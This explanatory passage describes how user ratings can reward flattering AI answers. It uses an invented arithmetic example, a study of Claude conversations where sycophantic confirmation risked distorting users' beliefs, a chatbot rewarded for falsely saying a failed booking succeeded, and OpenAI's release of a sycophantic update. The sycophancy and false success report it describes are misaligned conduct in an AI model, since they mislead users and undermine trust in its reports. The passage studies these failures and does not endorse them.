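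Ratings can favour a flattering answer even when a frank one would satisfy more users. In an invented example, a thousand people get a frank answer. It satisfies 800, of whom 1% click thumbs-up, and annoys 200, of whom 5% click thumbs-down, so it gets 8 ups and 10 downs. Another thousand get a flattering answer, which satisfies only 600. But 100 of those are delighted, and 10 of them click thumbs-up, as do 5 of the other 500. The remaining 400 find the answer slightly off, but only 4 of them click thumbs-down. The flattering answer therefore gets 15 ups and 4 downs.

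Data from Claude also suggest that ratings can reward the wrong thing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this received a thumbs-up more often than average. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by sycophantically confirming what the user already thought.

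The raters chose to respond, so they may not be typical, and the researchers could not tell from most conversations whether any harm followed. But the researchers found people who had sent a message Claude wrote for them and regretted it at once. Others may have had similar regrets and never returned to say so. A thumbs-up records how the user felt at the time, and users who later change their minds often don't report it. Feedback from Williams and colleagues' simulated users had the same weakness, since they rewarded a chatbot for telling them a failed booking had succeeded.

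Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to give more weight to expert testers and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the ratings are good.
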